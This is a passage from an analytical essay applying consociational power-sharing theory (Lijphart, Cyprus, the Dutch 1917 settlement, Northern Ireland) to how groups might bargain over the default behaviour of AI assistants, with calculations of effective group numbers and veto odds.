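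Many Greek Cypriots thought it unfair that 18 percent of the population should have 30 percent of the jobs and be able to stop the government from raising money. In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen constitutional changes that would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities and cut the Turkish Cypriots' share of jobs to match their share of the population. Turkey rejected them. Fighting broke out in December and the Turkish Cypriots left the government, though whether they walked out or were driven out is still disputed. Greek Cypriots ran it alone from then on.

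Lijphart attributes the failure to the Greek Cypriots' solid majority. This fits the sequence of events fairly well, because they tried to remove the minority's powers and could govern without the Turkish Cypriots once the settlement failed. But Cyprus also lacked other conditions that power-sharing is supposed to need. Outsiders had written the terms, many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition. One case can't show how much of the failure was due to the size of the majority.

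In *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), Rabushka and Shepsle discuss Cyprus in a chapter on majority domination, along with Northern Ireland and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka). They describe majorities denying minorities political freedoms and a proportional share of the public sector. Cyprus in 1960 fits this pattern awkwardly, because on paper the Turkish Cypriot minority had far more than its proportional share. Generous guarantees protected the Turkish Cypriots for a while, but also gave the majority a grievance.

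Lijphart writes that the minority veto is usually an informal understanding, and that countries put it in the constitution mainly where one or a few minorities face a solid majority. Cyprus, Belgium and the former Czechoslovakia all did this. Formal vetoes therefore tend to appear where the minority most needs them and the majority has the most reason to resent them.

A small minority can use a veto without bringing down the system, as happened in India. In 1985 its Supreme Court ruled, in the Shah Bano case, that a divorced Muslim woman was entitled to financial support from her former husband. Many Muslims saw this as an attack on their separate family law, and the government had parliament pass a law that reversed the ruling. Because Hindus were so divided, no majority segment was ready to take the concession back. But the episode strengthened the opponents of separate family laws, and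 the Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, went on to campaign against what its leader called "minorityism".

An assistant built for one country could face something like the Cypriot problem. Suppose 80 percent of its users belonged to one religious community, and the other 20 percent belonged to a second community that could block any change to the assistant's default answers on family life. The larger community would probably urge the developer to abolish the veto the first time the smaller one used it on something important. A global assistant is less likely to have this problem, provided no group makes up such a large share of its users.

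### The effective number of groups

A plain count of groups treats a group with 1 percent of the population as equal to one with 60 percent. The effective number of groups corrects for this. Write each group's share as a fraction of the whole, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the result:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum in the brackets is the probability that two people picked at random belong to the same group. With a split of 80 to 20, it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so N is 1/0.68, or about 1.5. With two equal groups, N is exactly 2. Squaring makes large groups count for more, so adding a tiny third group barely changes the result. Cyprus has an N of about 1.4 if we count only its two main communities.

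The Dutch pillars are harder to count because there are several ways to measure their size. In the 1963 election, the Catholic party won 31.9 percent of the vote, Labour 28.0, the two main Protestant parties 17.3 between them, and the Liberals 10.3. If we count the two Protestant parties as one group, leave out the small parties, and rescale the four shares to add up to 100 percent, N is about 3.5. In the 1960 census, about 40 percent of the population was Catholic, 38 percent belonged to the two main Protestant groups, and 18 percent had no church. N is about 3 if the Protestants count as one group, and 3.5 if the Dutch Reformed and the stricter Calvinists count separately. All of these figures are close to Lijphart's ideal of three or four segments.

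N is less informative about majorities. If it is below 2, one group must have more than half the population. If it is 4 or more, no group can. Between 2 and 4, there may or may not be a majority. Three equal groups have an N of 3.0 and no majority, while one group with 55 percent and nine with 5 percent each have an N of 3.1 and a majority. Anyone who reports N should therefore include the largest group's share.

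### Dividing the world in three ways

The Pew Research Center estimates that in 2020 Christians were 28.8 percent of the world's population, Muslims 25.6 percent, people with no religious affiliation 24.2 percent, Hindus 14.9 percent and Buddhists 4.1 percent. Everyone else, including Jews, made up about 2.4 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 0.2315, so N is about 4.3. On these figures, no religion has a majority, the three largest groups are similar in size, and N is only slightly above Lijphart's ideal.

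The same people form very different segments when we divide them by country or first language. The estimates below use the United Nations' 2025 population figures and the 2025 edition of *Ethnologue*, a reference work on the world's languages.

| Division of the world's population | Largest group | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Christians, 29 percent | 4.3 |
| Country | India, 18 percent | About 14 |
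| First language | Mandarin Chinese, 12 percent | About 37 |

None of these divisions produces a majority, so the world meets that condition however we count. It nearly meets the condition of having few segments when divided by religion, but falls far short when divided by language. The language figure also depends on how languages are defined. *Ethnologue* lists the spoken varieties of Arabic separately, and counting them as one language lowers N to about 35.

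The choice between counting groups by religion and by language has to depend on the dispute they are supposed to settle. Otherwise, someone who wanted power-sharing to look feasible could choose religion and report 4.3, while a skeptic could choose language and report 37, and both calculations would be correct. Religion is a reasonable basis for bargaining over how an assistant discusses abortion, but it has little to do with whether the assistant works properly in Bengali.

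### What the effective number leaves out

Lijphart called the precision of this measure "very deceptive". He discussed one study that counted ethnic groups but left out religion. It arrived at 1.08 for the Netherlands and 1.01 for Austria, which made two of his classic divided societies look almost homogeneous. It also gave Luxembourg 1.63 and India 1.72, and he asked whether anyone could really claim that Luxembourg was almost as divided as India.

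Including religion would fix part of this, but it would still miss splits inside a religious group. Belgium and Austria were both overwhelmingly Catholic, at least nominally, but were deeply divided between supporters of the church and people who wanted to reduce its power. The figure for world religions has the same weakness. Pew has estimated that about half of Christians are Catholic, 37 percent Protestant and 12 percent Orthodox, and that roughly seven in eight Muslims are Sunni. If we count these branches separately, N rises from 4.3 to about 6. Dividing them further could raise it much more, since a liberal Episcopalian and a Pentecostal are both Protestants but may agree on very little about what an assistant should say.

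People with no religious affiliation pose the opposite problem. They include committed atheists, people who believe in a god but belong to no church, and much of China's population. It is hard to see who could speak for all of them. Excluding them and rescaling the other shares lowers N to 3.3. N for religion can therefore range from 3.3 to 6, depending on classification decisions that reasonable people would make differently.

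Lijphart also objects that the formula ignores how deep a division is. Catholics and Protestants were the main religious groups in both Northern Ireland and the Netherlands, but the division led to decades of killing only in Northern Ireland. The formula counts the difference between English and Welsh people the same as one between groups that can't understand each other's language. For AI, we could weight each division by how far the groups differ in what they want from an assistant, but nobody has measured this well enough to set the weights.

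His remaining objection is that the formula can't show whether the groups have separate organizations, which is the test AI users fail most clearly.

We can't use the measure to decide which groups to count, but it is still useful for comparing the sizes of groups already identified on other grounds, or for showing that one group dominates a sample.

### How the number of groups affects consent

More groups mean more relationships to manage. The number of pairs among n groups is n(n − 1)/2, so four groups have 6 pairs and twenty have 190. If each pair needs a private understanding on just one subject, twenty groups must reach more than thirty times as many understandings as four.

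Vetoes make the number of groups matter even more. Suppose that a proposal needs every group's consent and that each group accepts it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With four groups, the probability that all accept is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. With twenty, it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. For twenty groups to reach 66 percent, each would have to accept with probability of about 0.98. A developer that gave twenty groups a veto could therefore see most proposals fail even if each group accepted nine out of ten.

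This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the groups decide independently. Groups often object to the same thing. If their objections all come from one unclear sentence, either every group rejects the proposal or none does, and the chance of full agreement stays at 90 percent however many groups there are. In other cases, wording that persuades one group makes another object. Making an assistant more willing to describe contraception to teenagers may satisfy a medical association and, for the same reason, lose a church's support.

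If all we know is that each group accepts 90 percent of proposals, the share accepted by every group can be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent with four groups, and from zero to 90 percent with twenty. The lowest figures occur when the groups' objections overlap as little as possible. The figures of 66 and 12 percent fall within those ranges. With more groups, the outcome depends much more on how their objections are related.

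The calculation also allows groups only to accept or reject a proposal, while real negotiators can revise it. They can trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another, which is how the Dutch reached their 1917 settlement on schools and voting rights. Such bargaining can raise the chance of agreement well above the calculated figure. But it can also lower it, because a group that knows its consent is essential may reject a proposal it likes in order to get more, and with twenty vetoes, twenty groups could try this.

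Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, warns that minority vetoes make deadlock a strong possibility. Deadlock over an assistant would be less dramatic than deadlock over a national budget, because the assistant would keep answering questions under the old rule. But this would favor any group that already likes the old rule, since it could keep that rule in place by refusing to agree to anything else.

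The usual remedy is to limit the veto to questions that affect a group's vital interests. If twenty groups take part but only four have a veto on a particular question, the simple model gives 66 percent again. Letting groups settle more questions separately also helps. Switzerland leaves most decisions to its cantons, so fewer matters need agreement at the national level. An AI developer could do something similar by having groups jointly decide only the defaults that all users share and letting each group choose its own settings for the rest. The groups would still have to agree on which questions to decide jointly, and that might be the hardest agreement to reach.

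### Who uses AI systems

The world's population is only a stand-in for the people who use a particular system. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, or around 10 percent of the world's adults. These users could easily differ from other adults in religion, language and much else.

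Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 gives some of the clearest figures by country. The United States accounted for 21.6 percent of the use of Claude's consumer app, and India, in second place, for 7.2 percent. The US has about 4 percent of the world's population and India about 18 percent, so Americans were heavily overrepresented and Indians underrepresented. Still, no country came close to a majority. Since every other country had a share of 7.2 percent or less, these figures put the effective number of countries somewhere between 10 and 19.

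ChatGPT is probably at least as widely spread. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. That would be somewhat more than a tenth of its users worldwide.

These figures mostly leave out China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI there in June 2025, most of whom presumably used Chinese systems. The users of ByteDance's Doubao, which was built for that market, are overwhelmingly from China. If they resemble the Chinese population, more than 90 percent are also Han Chinese, which gives an effective number of ethnic groups of about 1.2. Whether AI users have a majority segment therefore depends on which assistant they use.

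Good figures by language are harder to find. WildChat, a dataset that Wenting Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who let researchers record them in return for free access. About 53 percent of the exchanges were in English, 13 percent in Chinese and 12 percent in Russian. On that evidence, English has a narrow majority, and the effective number of languages is only about 3.

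That is far from the 37 for first languages, but the two figures measure different things. Someone in Lagos or Mumbai may write to an assistant in English because it answers better in English, or because she works in English. The WildChat users were also volunteers who found the service through a website popular with programmers, and the data are more than two years old. They show that English can dominate a system's conversations, but not that most of its users are native English speakers.

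The balance also depends on whether we count people or messages. Anthropic's country figures measure use, so a programmer who works with Claude all day counts for more than someone who asks it for a recipe once a month. In the ChatGPT study, people under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults whose age was known. Young adults could therefore send close to a majority of messages while being a much smaller share of users. For power-sharing, people are the better unit, because a group shouldn't gain representatives for sending more messages.

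The shares can change quickly whichever unit one picks. The same study used first names to estimate the shares of men and women. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically female names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. Men and women aren't segments in Lijphart's sense, but the example shows that a majority can become a minority within eighteen months.

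### Who gets consulted

The people a developer consults can be a very different mix from its users. Everyone who voted in Anthropic's 2023 experiment with Polis was an American adult, so the effective number of countries was 1, for a model that people in many countries might use. For the five countries in the Community Alignment project, the effective number would have been 5 if each had supplied the same number of people. The researchers would have designed that balance, and it would have given Italy as much weight as India.

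Anthropic later used an AI interviewer to ask roughly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and published the study in March 2026. This group matches the user base better than a panel of Americans does, but its members chose to take part, and being interviewed didn't give them a vote.

A majority in a sample matters because developers can train a model on the sample's preferences. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose 60 percent of the raters come from one country and prefer a blunt answer to a medical question, while the rest prefer a gentle one. If the developer pools all the ratings, the model will learn to be blunt with everyone. Those raters then prevail as a majority segment would in a parliament, even if people from their country make up only a fifth of the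 users.

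## Finding leaders who can bargain and bring their followers along

Power-sharing depends on leaders who can bargain. People who rate a model's answers can outvote one another, but they can't bargain. Lijphart argued in 1969 that leaders must be able to accommodate the rival demands of their groups, which means working with the leaders of the other groups. They will do this only if they are committed to keeping the common system going, which requires understanding how dangerous fragmentation would be.

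Power-sharing therefore depends on leaders seeing the danger. In *Verzuiling, pacificatie en kentering in de Nederlandse politiek*, Lijphart (1968) argues that cooperation among leaders kept Dutch politics stable, and he looks for what made them willing to cooperate. One reason was that every pillar was a permanent minority. Another was the mix of classes inside the religious parties, which pushed their leaders toward moderation.

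The 1969 list leaves out followers, but the American political scientist Eric Nordlinger put them at the center of his 1972 book on conflict regulation. In the thesis *Regulation of Communal Conflict*, Olson (1977) tests Nordlinger's theory on Austria, Lebanon and Malaysia and names two of its conditions. One is "structured elite predominance", meaning that leaders can count on their followers to go along. The other is that leaders are secure against second-rank leaders. Nordlinger thought predominance could come from public indifference to politics, habits of deference, patronage or disciplined mass parties. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, who have written about Northern Ireland for decades, similarly argue that leaders need enough freedom within their own group to compromise without being accused of treachery.

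Dutch leaders had a lot of freedom to negotiate. Lijphart credits the country's many associations, which gave members somewhere to take their complaints. A small circle usually ran each association, and both Catholic and Calvinist teaching stressed obedience. Members seldom objected, though leaders had to keep in mind that they might.

Deference also lets leaders serve their own interests. Butenschøn reports Ronald Kieve's Marxist objection that power-sharing let each pillar's leaders settle matters among themselves while workers stayed divided. For most of the period, the Catholic hierarchy forbade Catholic workers to cooperate with workers from other groups, especially Socialists. A religious body that bargained with an AI developer could likewise put its authority over believers ahead of what believers want.

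Leaders would need less obedience from AI users than Dutch leaders needed from voters. Citizens who reject a political deal can strike, riot or elect someone else. Users can complain, switch to another assistant or find ways around a new default, but they can't stop the developer from installing it. Because of this, their leaders also have less to offer the developer. It has little reason to make concessions to a bishop who can't promise that Catholics will stay as customers or stop complaining.

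### The Dutch settlement of 1917

The Dutch had argued for decades over school funding and the right to vote. The religious parties wanted the state to fund religious schools on the same terms as state schools. The Socialists wanted the vote for all men, and by 1912 all three liberal parties did too. *Pacificatie*, a chapter in a Dutch parliamentary history, describes how the two issues came to be negotiated together.

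According to *Pacificatie*, the liberals and Socialists won 55 of the 100 seats in the lower house in the 1913 election. Extending the vote required a constitutional amendment, which in the end needed a two-thirds majority, so they were at least twelve votes short. The religious parties could supply those votes, and everyone knew they would want something for their schools in return.

The new prime minister, Pieter Cort van der Linden, was a liberal from outside parliament who offered to act as an "honest broker". He called the school dispute a wedge that made two peoples out of one. His government set up a fourteen-member commission. Each parliamentary group sent its political leader, who could commit the party, and a second member, preferably an expert on education. The religious parties hesitated to take part. The Catholics and one Protestant party soon dropped their objections, and the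 other Protestant party, the Anti-Revolutionaries, gave in later, with some resentment.

The resulting bargain gave men the vote regardless of income and gave religious schools the same public funding as state schools. It also replaced district elections with proportional representation. *Een christelijk-liberale synthese* (Harinck, van Kessel and Krabbendam, 2018), a collection on the settlement's centenary, examines what each side got out of it.

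| Party | What it gained | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics | Equal school funding and, as it turned out, sixty years at the center of power | A vote for each individual man, an idea many of them disliked |
| Anti-Revolutionaries | Equal school funding | A suffrage they associated with the French Revolution |
| Liberals | Votes for all men | The end of the state school as the standard, and no vote yet for women |
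| Socialists | Votes for all men, their leader's greatest wish | Very little, since he favored equal school funding anyway |

The Socialist leader, Pieter Jelles Troelstra, had practical reasons for favoring it. Some state schools wouldn't employ socialist teachers, who could now find work elsewhere. He also hoped that religious workers would support his party's economic demands once the school question was settled. A trade was possible because the Socialists and the religious parties cared most about different things.

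Party members accepted the deal partly because each party could show them something it had wanted for years. The leaders also avoided giving them a chance to reject it. A constitutional change had to pass parliament twice, with an election in between, and the parties agreed not to run against one another's incumbents. In November 1917 only one senator voted against the change, an Anti-Revolutionary who still objected to universal suffrage on principle.

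The two-thirds rule partly explains the settlement, which Lijphart attributes to far-sighted leaders. If a simple majority had been enough, the liberals and Socialists could have extended the vote without giving the religious parties anything. AI norm-setting has no such rule, so a developer can change a default without anyone else's vote.

The leaders also shared power less after 1917 than one might expect. In the centenary volume by Harinck and colleagues, the historian Friso Wielenga points out that the religious parties governed alone for 17 of the 22 years between the wars, and that the Socialists didn't enter a national cabinet until 1939. Even so, the bargain on schools and votes lasted. Apparently, a few well-chosen trades can last without permanent joint government. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where a standing council of group leaders would be hard to set up.

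Wielenga also notes that Dutch politics stayed stable after 1967, although voters had stopped deferring to their leaders. This is only weak evidence against the idea that power-sharing needs deference, because the pillars were breaking up at the same time, so leaders had less conflict to contain.

### A tradition of accommodation

Cort van der Linden's commission brought together people who already knew how to bargain. Daalder traces this skill to the old Dutch Republic, which had no central executive that could give orders, so city councils, cities and provinces routinely had to reach agreements with one another. When new groups demanded a place in politics, leaders were used to making room. Daalder found similar habits in Switzerland, where merchants ran many cities and the cantons had long had to adjust to one another's religion.

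Daalder's objection led Lijphart to add a tradition of accommodation to his list. The objection also rests on how weak the groups still were. Around 1910, perhaps only the Calvinists had a well-organized mass following, so no group could have split the country.

Lijphart still defended his account in the 1990 edition of his Dutch book. He replied that if old habits had been enough, leaders would have settled the disputes one at a time. Instead, the disputes piled up for decades, and then the parties resolved them in a single package within a few years. He conceded that it would be an exaggeration to say civil war was looming.

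The two accounts are compatible, because habit can explain why Dutch leaders knew how to make a package deal and fear can help explain why they made one when they did. But if the habit is necessary, power-sharing will be hard to introduce elsewhere, as Daalder warned. He added that leaders of newly independent countries often had old traditions of compromise but saw them as obstacles to modernization.

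Groups that disagree about AI have some relevant practice. In England, a conference of four committees must agree on each local authority's syllabus for religious education. One committee represents the Church of England, another the other churches and faiths, another the teachers, and the last the authority itself. Each committee has one vote, and the syllabus needs all four. If they can't agree, the government steps in. Versions of this system have operated since 1944, so English religious leaders have some eighty years of experience in agreeing on what to tell other people's children about religion. Agreeing on what an AI assistant should tell them is a fairly similar task.

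But such experience is local. An English vicar and an English imam may have sat on the same committee for years, but that doesn't improve relations between Hindu and Muslim organizations in India. Choosing leaders for this experience also favors groups already represented on such committees. Humanists needed a 2023 court ruling to establish that an English council couldn't exclude them from its religious education body merely because their beliefs aren't religious. A developer that relied on existing interfaith bodies would get people who are good at compromise but leave out much of the quarter of the world's population that has no religion.

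### Rivals within the group

Leaders who compromise can lose their positions to rivals who don't. Horowitz argues that moderates who cooperate across an ethnic divide risk being accused of betraying their own group, which often deters them from trying. Daalder describes the same strain, and the historian Val Lorwin called the second-rank leaders who exploit it *Lumpenelites*. These leaders have every reason to stir up the members against those above them.

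Northern Ireland is the usual example. The Ulster Unionists and the Social Democratic and Labour Party, the more moderate parties on each side, did most to bring about the power-sharing agreement of 1998. Five years later both had fallen behind tougher rivals, the Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin.

Horowitz also found that few countries with serious ethnic conflict adopt power-sharing. In the regions where ethnic conflict is most intense, 78 countries had at least one serious incident between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 of them adopted any form of power-sharing, and nine of the arrangements lasted more than five years. Fear of internal rivals is only one reason. Majorities also usually prefer to rule alone, and rebels can often go back to fighting.

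Horowitz's alternative is to make politicians depend on votes from outside their own group, so that moderation wins elections. He cites Malaysia, where the leading Malay party needed Chinese votes in the 1950s and formed a lasting alliance to get them. He thinks Lijphart was wrong to count Malaysia as a power-sharing democracy, because the country had neither a minority veto nor proportional shares.

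Consociationalists answer that the tougher parties can share power too. The Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin formed a government together in 2007. In a 2009 article, *Extremist Outbidding in Ethnic Party Systems Is Not Inevitable*, Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary argued that voters wanted the strongest possible defender at the negotiating table, and that both parties had softened their positions as they grew. Northern Ireland allocates cabinet posts by party size, so a party that refuses to take part gives up its share.

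This is a good answer to the claim that outbidding destroys power-sharing, although the government has since collapsed twice, for about three years from 2017 and two years from 2022. It's less reassuring for individual leaders, because those who took the risk in 1998 lost out to those who had waited. Anyone who remembers that has a reason not to go first.

Some Dutch Socialists had the same fear. After the 1913 election, the liberals offered Troelstra's Socialists three cabinet posts. *Pacificatie* reports that party members who opposed accepting worried mainly about losing ground to a smaller left-wing party and the anarchists, one of whose leaders had already attacked Troelstra for visiting the queen. The Socialists turned the posts down and promptly lost three of their 18 seats in by-elections, so in this instance voters punished the refusal to cooperate. Yet the party was willing to sit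 on the schools commission, probably because a seat there didn't make it responsible for the government's army budget.

A leader who bargained over an AI system would be easier to attack than a Dutch party leader, because the Dutch did much of their negotiating in private. If a church accepted a compromise on how an assistant discusses abortion, any critic could ask the assistant about abortion and circulate the answer with the bishop's name attached. What the church gained in return, perhaps better answers about its own teaching, would be much harder to show in a screenshot.

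### Who could speak for AI users

Several kinds of people could plausibly represent others in norm-setting. Their ability to negotiate and to bind their members matters, and so does whether members can replace a leader who bargains badly. Otherwise, members who defer to a leader have no way to limit what that leader agrees to.

| Candidate | Able to negotiate? | Able to bind anyone? | Replaceable by those represented? |
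|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected participants | With one another | No | No |
| Religious bodies | Yes, if they have a recognized leadership | Their own institutions, and some believers | Seldom |
| Governments | Yes | Yes, by law and within their territory | In democracies |
| Civil society organizations | Yes | Members of a union or association, to a degree | In membership organizations |
| User groups | Rarely | No | Only informally |

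Randomly selected participants are the most willing of these to change their minds, since they have no position to protect. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 members of the public and a judge, recommended in 2017 that the country relax its abortion law. The assembly couldn't commit anyone else to its recommendation, so the question went to a referendum, where two thirds of voters agreed. An AI developer that convened such a panel would get a considered opinion, but would have nobody to renegotiate the deal with a year later.

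Religious bodies come closest to the Dutch model, some more than others. The Catholic Church has a hierarchy that can sign agreements, and it runs schools and hospitals that could adopt an agreed setting. Sunni Islam has respected scholars and institutions but no one with comparable authority, and each Southern Baptist congregation governs itself. Even the Catholic hierarchy has limited influence over what members do. Many Catholics have used contraception since Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban in 1968, and they are unlikely to feel bound by a bishop's agreement on how ChatGPT discusses it.

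Governments can negotiate and enforce agreements, but they represent whole countries. An Indian minister who objects to an AI assistant's answers speaks for a state in which Hindus and Muslims may want opposite things. Governments are suitable representatives if the segments are nations, but if the segments are religions or political camps, a government would speak for whichever camp was in office.

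Civil society organizations range from unions with elected officers to charities that answer mainly to donors. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents on media, has shown that a charity with leverage can bargain. It and OpenAI had filed rival ballot measures in California on children's use of AI chatbots, and in January 2026 they agreed to combine them. The group's leverage was that it could have campaigned against OpenAI in an election. But parents hadn't chosen it to represent them and didn't have to accept what it agreed to.

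Users have occasionally forced a change without leaders. When OpenAI replaced its older model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The users had no agreement with OpenAI to keep the model, and no organization with which the company would have had to renegotiate.

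### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The best-known joint statement on AI by religious leaders is the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in February 2020 and signed it with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's innovation ministry. Representatives of Judaism and Islam, including a member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the head of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, joined in January 2023. In July 2024, leaders from eleven religions, including Buddhism, Hinduism and Sikhism, endorsed it in Hiroshima.

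Signatories commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The document also calls for education about AI and laws that protect the vulnerable. It has no deadlines, inspections or penalties.

There seems to be no public evidence that any AI system behaves differently because of the Rome Call. Such an effect would be hard to prove, because Microsoft had already published six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Rome Call's six principles are the same with small changes of wording, so Microsoft could sign in 2020 without altering a product.

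The signings show that leaders of very different faiths will cooperate on AI, which meets one of Lijphart's requirements. But the text covers principles they can all favor, such as transparency, and leaves out the subjects on which their demands conflict, so it isn't evidence that they can accommodate rival demands. An agreement on how an assistant should answer a teenager who asks about leaving her religion would test that. Some of the leaders would have to give something up to reach it, as the Anti-Revolutionaries did when they accepted universal suffrage.

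It's also unclear whom the signatures on the Rome Call commit. A Catholic hospital doesn't have to buy different software because an academy in Rome signed it, and most believers have probably never heard of it. The Rome Call is better evidence that religious leaders get along than that they can get their followers to honor an agreement.

### What organized groups have obtained from developers

In 2025 and 2026 developers dealt with several organized groups, and performers got the clearest result. After OpenAI released the video app Sora 2 in the fall of 2025, users made videos that imitated the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. He went to his union, SAG-AFTRA, and in October the union, two large talent agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret in the statement and said it had strengthened protections for people who hadn't agreed to appear.

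SAG-AFTRA has most of what Nordlinger wanted in an organization. Its members elect its officers and vote on its contracts, and in 2023 they stayed on strike for almost four months at its request. It also had a specific complaint, a famous victim and some legal support. A church that dislikes an AI's answer about abortion has no comparable legal claim to the wording, so the union's success would be hard to repeat on moral questions.

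The American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, reached a different kind of agreement. In July 2025 it announced an academy to train teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy doesn't give the union a say in how the models behave, which suggests that developers will pay for access to an organized group even when they keep control of their norms.

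Developers have also consulted members of organized groups without negotiating with the groups themselves. The acknowledgments for Anthropic's 2026 constitution include a Catholic bishop, Paul Tighe, and a Catholic priest, Brendan McGuire. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 170 mental health clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. These experts may well have influenced the models more than any signed declaration has. But they advised as individuals, so the Catholic Church and the clinicians' professional associations remain free to reject the result.

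Agreements between developers are a separate case. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. This cooperation may make the systems safer. But the companies compete for customers, and each of them serves Catholics, Muslims and atheists. If they all adopted the same default on abortion, that would not settle the dispute between people who disagree about it, and anyone who disliked the default would have fewer alternatives.

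## Testing for shared loyalties and common external threats

A leader who gives ground in a negotiation has to explain it to followers, and in a divided country the usual explanation is that the country needed the agreement. This works only if the followers care about the country or fear what might happen to it. Two of Lijphart's nine conditions cover these motives: an overarching loyalty, meaning an attachment to the whole that members of every segment share, and a danger from outside. Lijphart's 2018 review of the conditions still concentrated on majorities and inequality, but people who argue that humanity will have to cooperate over AI usually appeal to loyalty and danger.

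### How a shared loyalty moderates conflict

Knappskog (2001), in *Consociationalism*, quotes Lijphart's view that it helps power-sharing if "an overarching sense of belonging together" partly offsets the divisions between segments. People can feel this without leaving their segment. A Dutch Calvinist, for example, could distrust Catholics and still want the Netherlands to exist. Cobb's dissertation, *Consociational Democracy*, notes that Dutch national unity was almost 300 years older than modern Dutch democracy.

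Shared loyalty gives a segment more to lose if the community breaks up. Suppose a segment values winning a dispute at g and keeping the community together at L, and thinks that refusing to compromise would break up the community with probability p. It gains by holding out only if g is greater than p × L. If g is 10, L is 20 and p is 0.3, the expected loss is 6, so the segment holds out. If its members care more about the community and L is 50, the expected loss is 15, so the segment does better to compromise.

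Cobb quotes the political scientists Austin Ranney and Willmoore Kendall, who wrote that a community's members must want to live together at least as much as they want to satisfy their separate interests. In the terms above, wanting both equally is enough only if refusing to compromise is certain to destroy the community. If the risk is smaller, their desire to live together has to be stronger.

For an AI assistant, L is probably very low because someone who dislikes one assistant can use another, and p is probably close to zero because the developer will keep running the assistant whether or not the groups agree. Even users who were deeply attached to it would have little reason to compromise, because their refusal wouldn't put it at risk. They would have more reason if, for example, a government threatened to ban the assistant unless the groups reached a settlement.

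### Telling loyalty from agreement

John Stuart Mill gave a useful test of loyalty in a nineteenth-century passage quoted by Grift (2019). He describes a nationality as people who have common sympathies, cooperate with one another more willingly than with outsiders, and want to live under the same government. He doesn't require them to agree on what that government should do.

Groups don't need shared loyalties to settle a policy they already agree on. If a church and a child-protection charity both want strict limits on sexual content, neither has to give anything up. They would need shared loyalties to settle a policy on contraception, because at least one of them will dislike the result.

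Using the same product is an even weaker basis for shared loyalty. Two people may both bank with HSBC, but neither would accept a worse mortgage to keep the other as a customer.

Loyalty is hard to measure even with direct surveys. Knappskog reports that in 1995 about 52 percent of people in Flanders identified first with Belgium and 25 percent with Flanders. In Wallonia the figures were 65 percent for Belgium and 18 percent for Wallonia. Fewer than 4 percent in either region felt exclusively Flemish or Walloon. Yet by Knappskog's account, Belgium scored no better than South Africa on Lijphart's 1985 list, partly because it lacked strong overarching loyalties. Both findings could be right, because the survey recorded which identity people put first but not what they would sacrifice for Belgium. Many people who felt Belgian may also have wanted Flanders to keep its own taxes.

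A measure of shared loyalty can also mislead when people who reject that loyalty have left. Lijphart writes that the only serious challenge to Indian nationalism came from the Muslim League, which claimed that Muslims were a separate nation. Partition removed that challenge in 1947 by creating Pakistan. India's remaining population was more united partly because many who rejected the common loyalty now lived in another country. A developer who surveyed only current users would likewise miss anyone who disliked the assistant enough to leave.

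### Common humanity, the nation and the product

The widest loyalty is to humanity as a whole, perhaps expressed through human rights. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) provides some evidence of it. In a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, most wanted countries to work together on common threats even if this meant compromising on some national interests. That is closer to loyalty than most survey answers, because it accepts giving something up. But "some national interests" is vague, and a person can support compromise in general while opposing every specific compromise.

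In a 2016 poll for the BBC, GlobeScan asked people in 18 countries whether they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country. Overall, 51 percent agreed and 43 percent disagreed. Agreement was about 70 percent in China and Nigeria but 30 percent in Germany. "Global citizen" probably meant different things to Chinese and German respondents, since it seems unlikely that the Chinese were more than twice as willing as the Germans to make sacrifices for foreigners.

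Human rights have a more definite text, but its wording is too general to resolve specific disputes. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with 48 votes in favor, none against and eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because the declaration includes a right to change one's religion. A teenager who asks an assistant about leaving her faith raises the same issue. People who all say they believe in human rights could disagree completely about how the assistant should answer, and their shared belief doesn't settle who should give way.

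National loyalty is much stronger, and it is what Lijphart had in mind. Wolff and Cordell interpret overarching loyalties as territorial ones. National loyalty could help with an assistant built for one country. Switzerland has a public model, Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released in 2025. A French-speaking Swiss user might accept a setting she disliked because a Swiss institution had chosen it after hearing people from every part of the country.

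The national loyalty that can unite groups within a country divides the users of a global assistant. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, a median of 55 percent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The median was 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. National loyalty would lead many users to prefer rules made by their own government rather than common ones.

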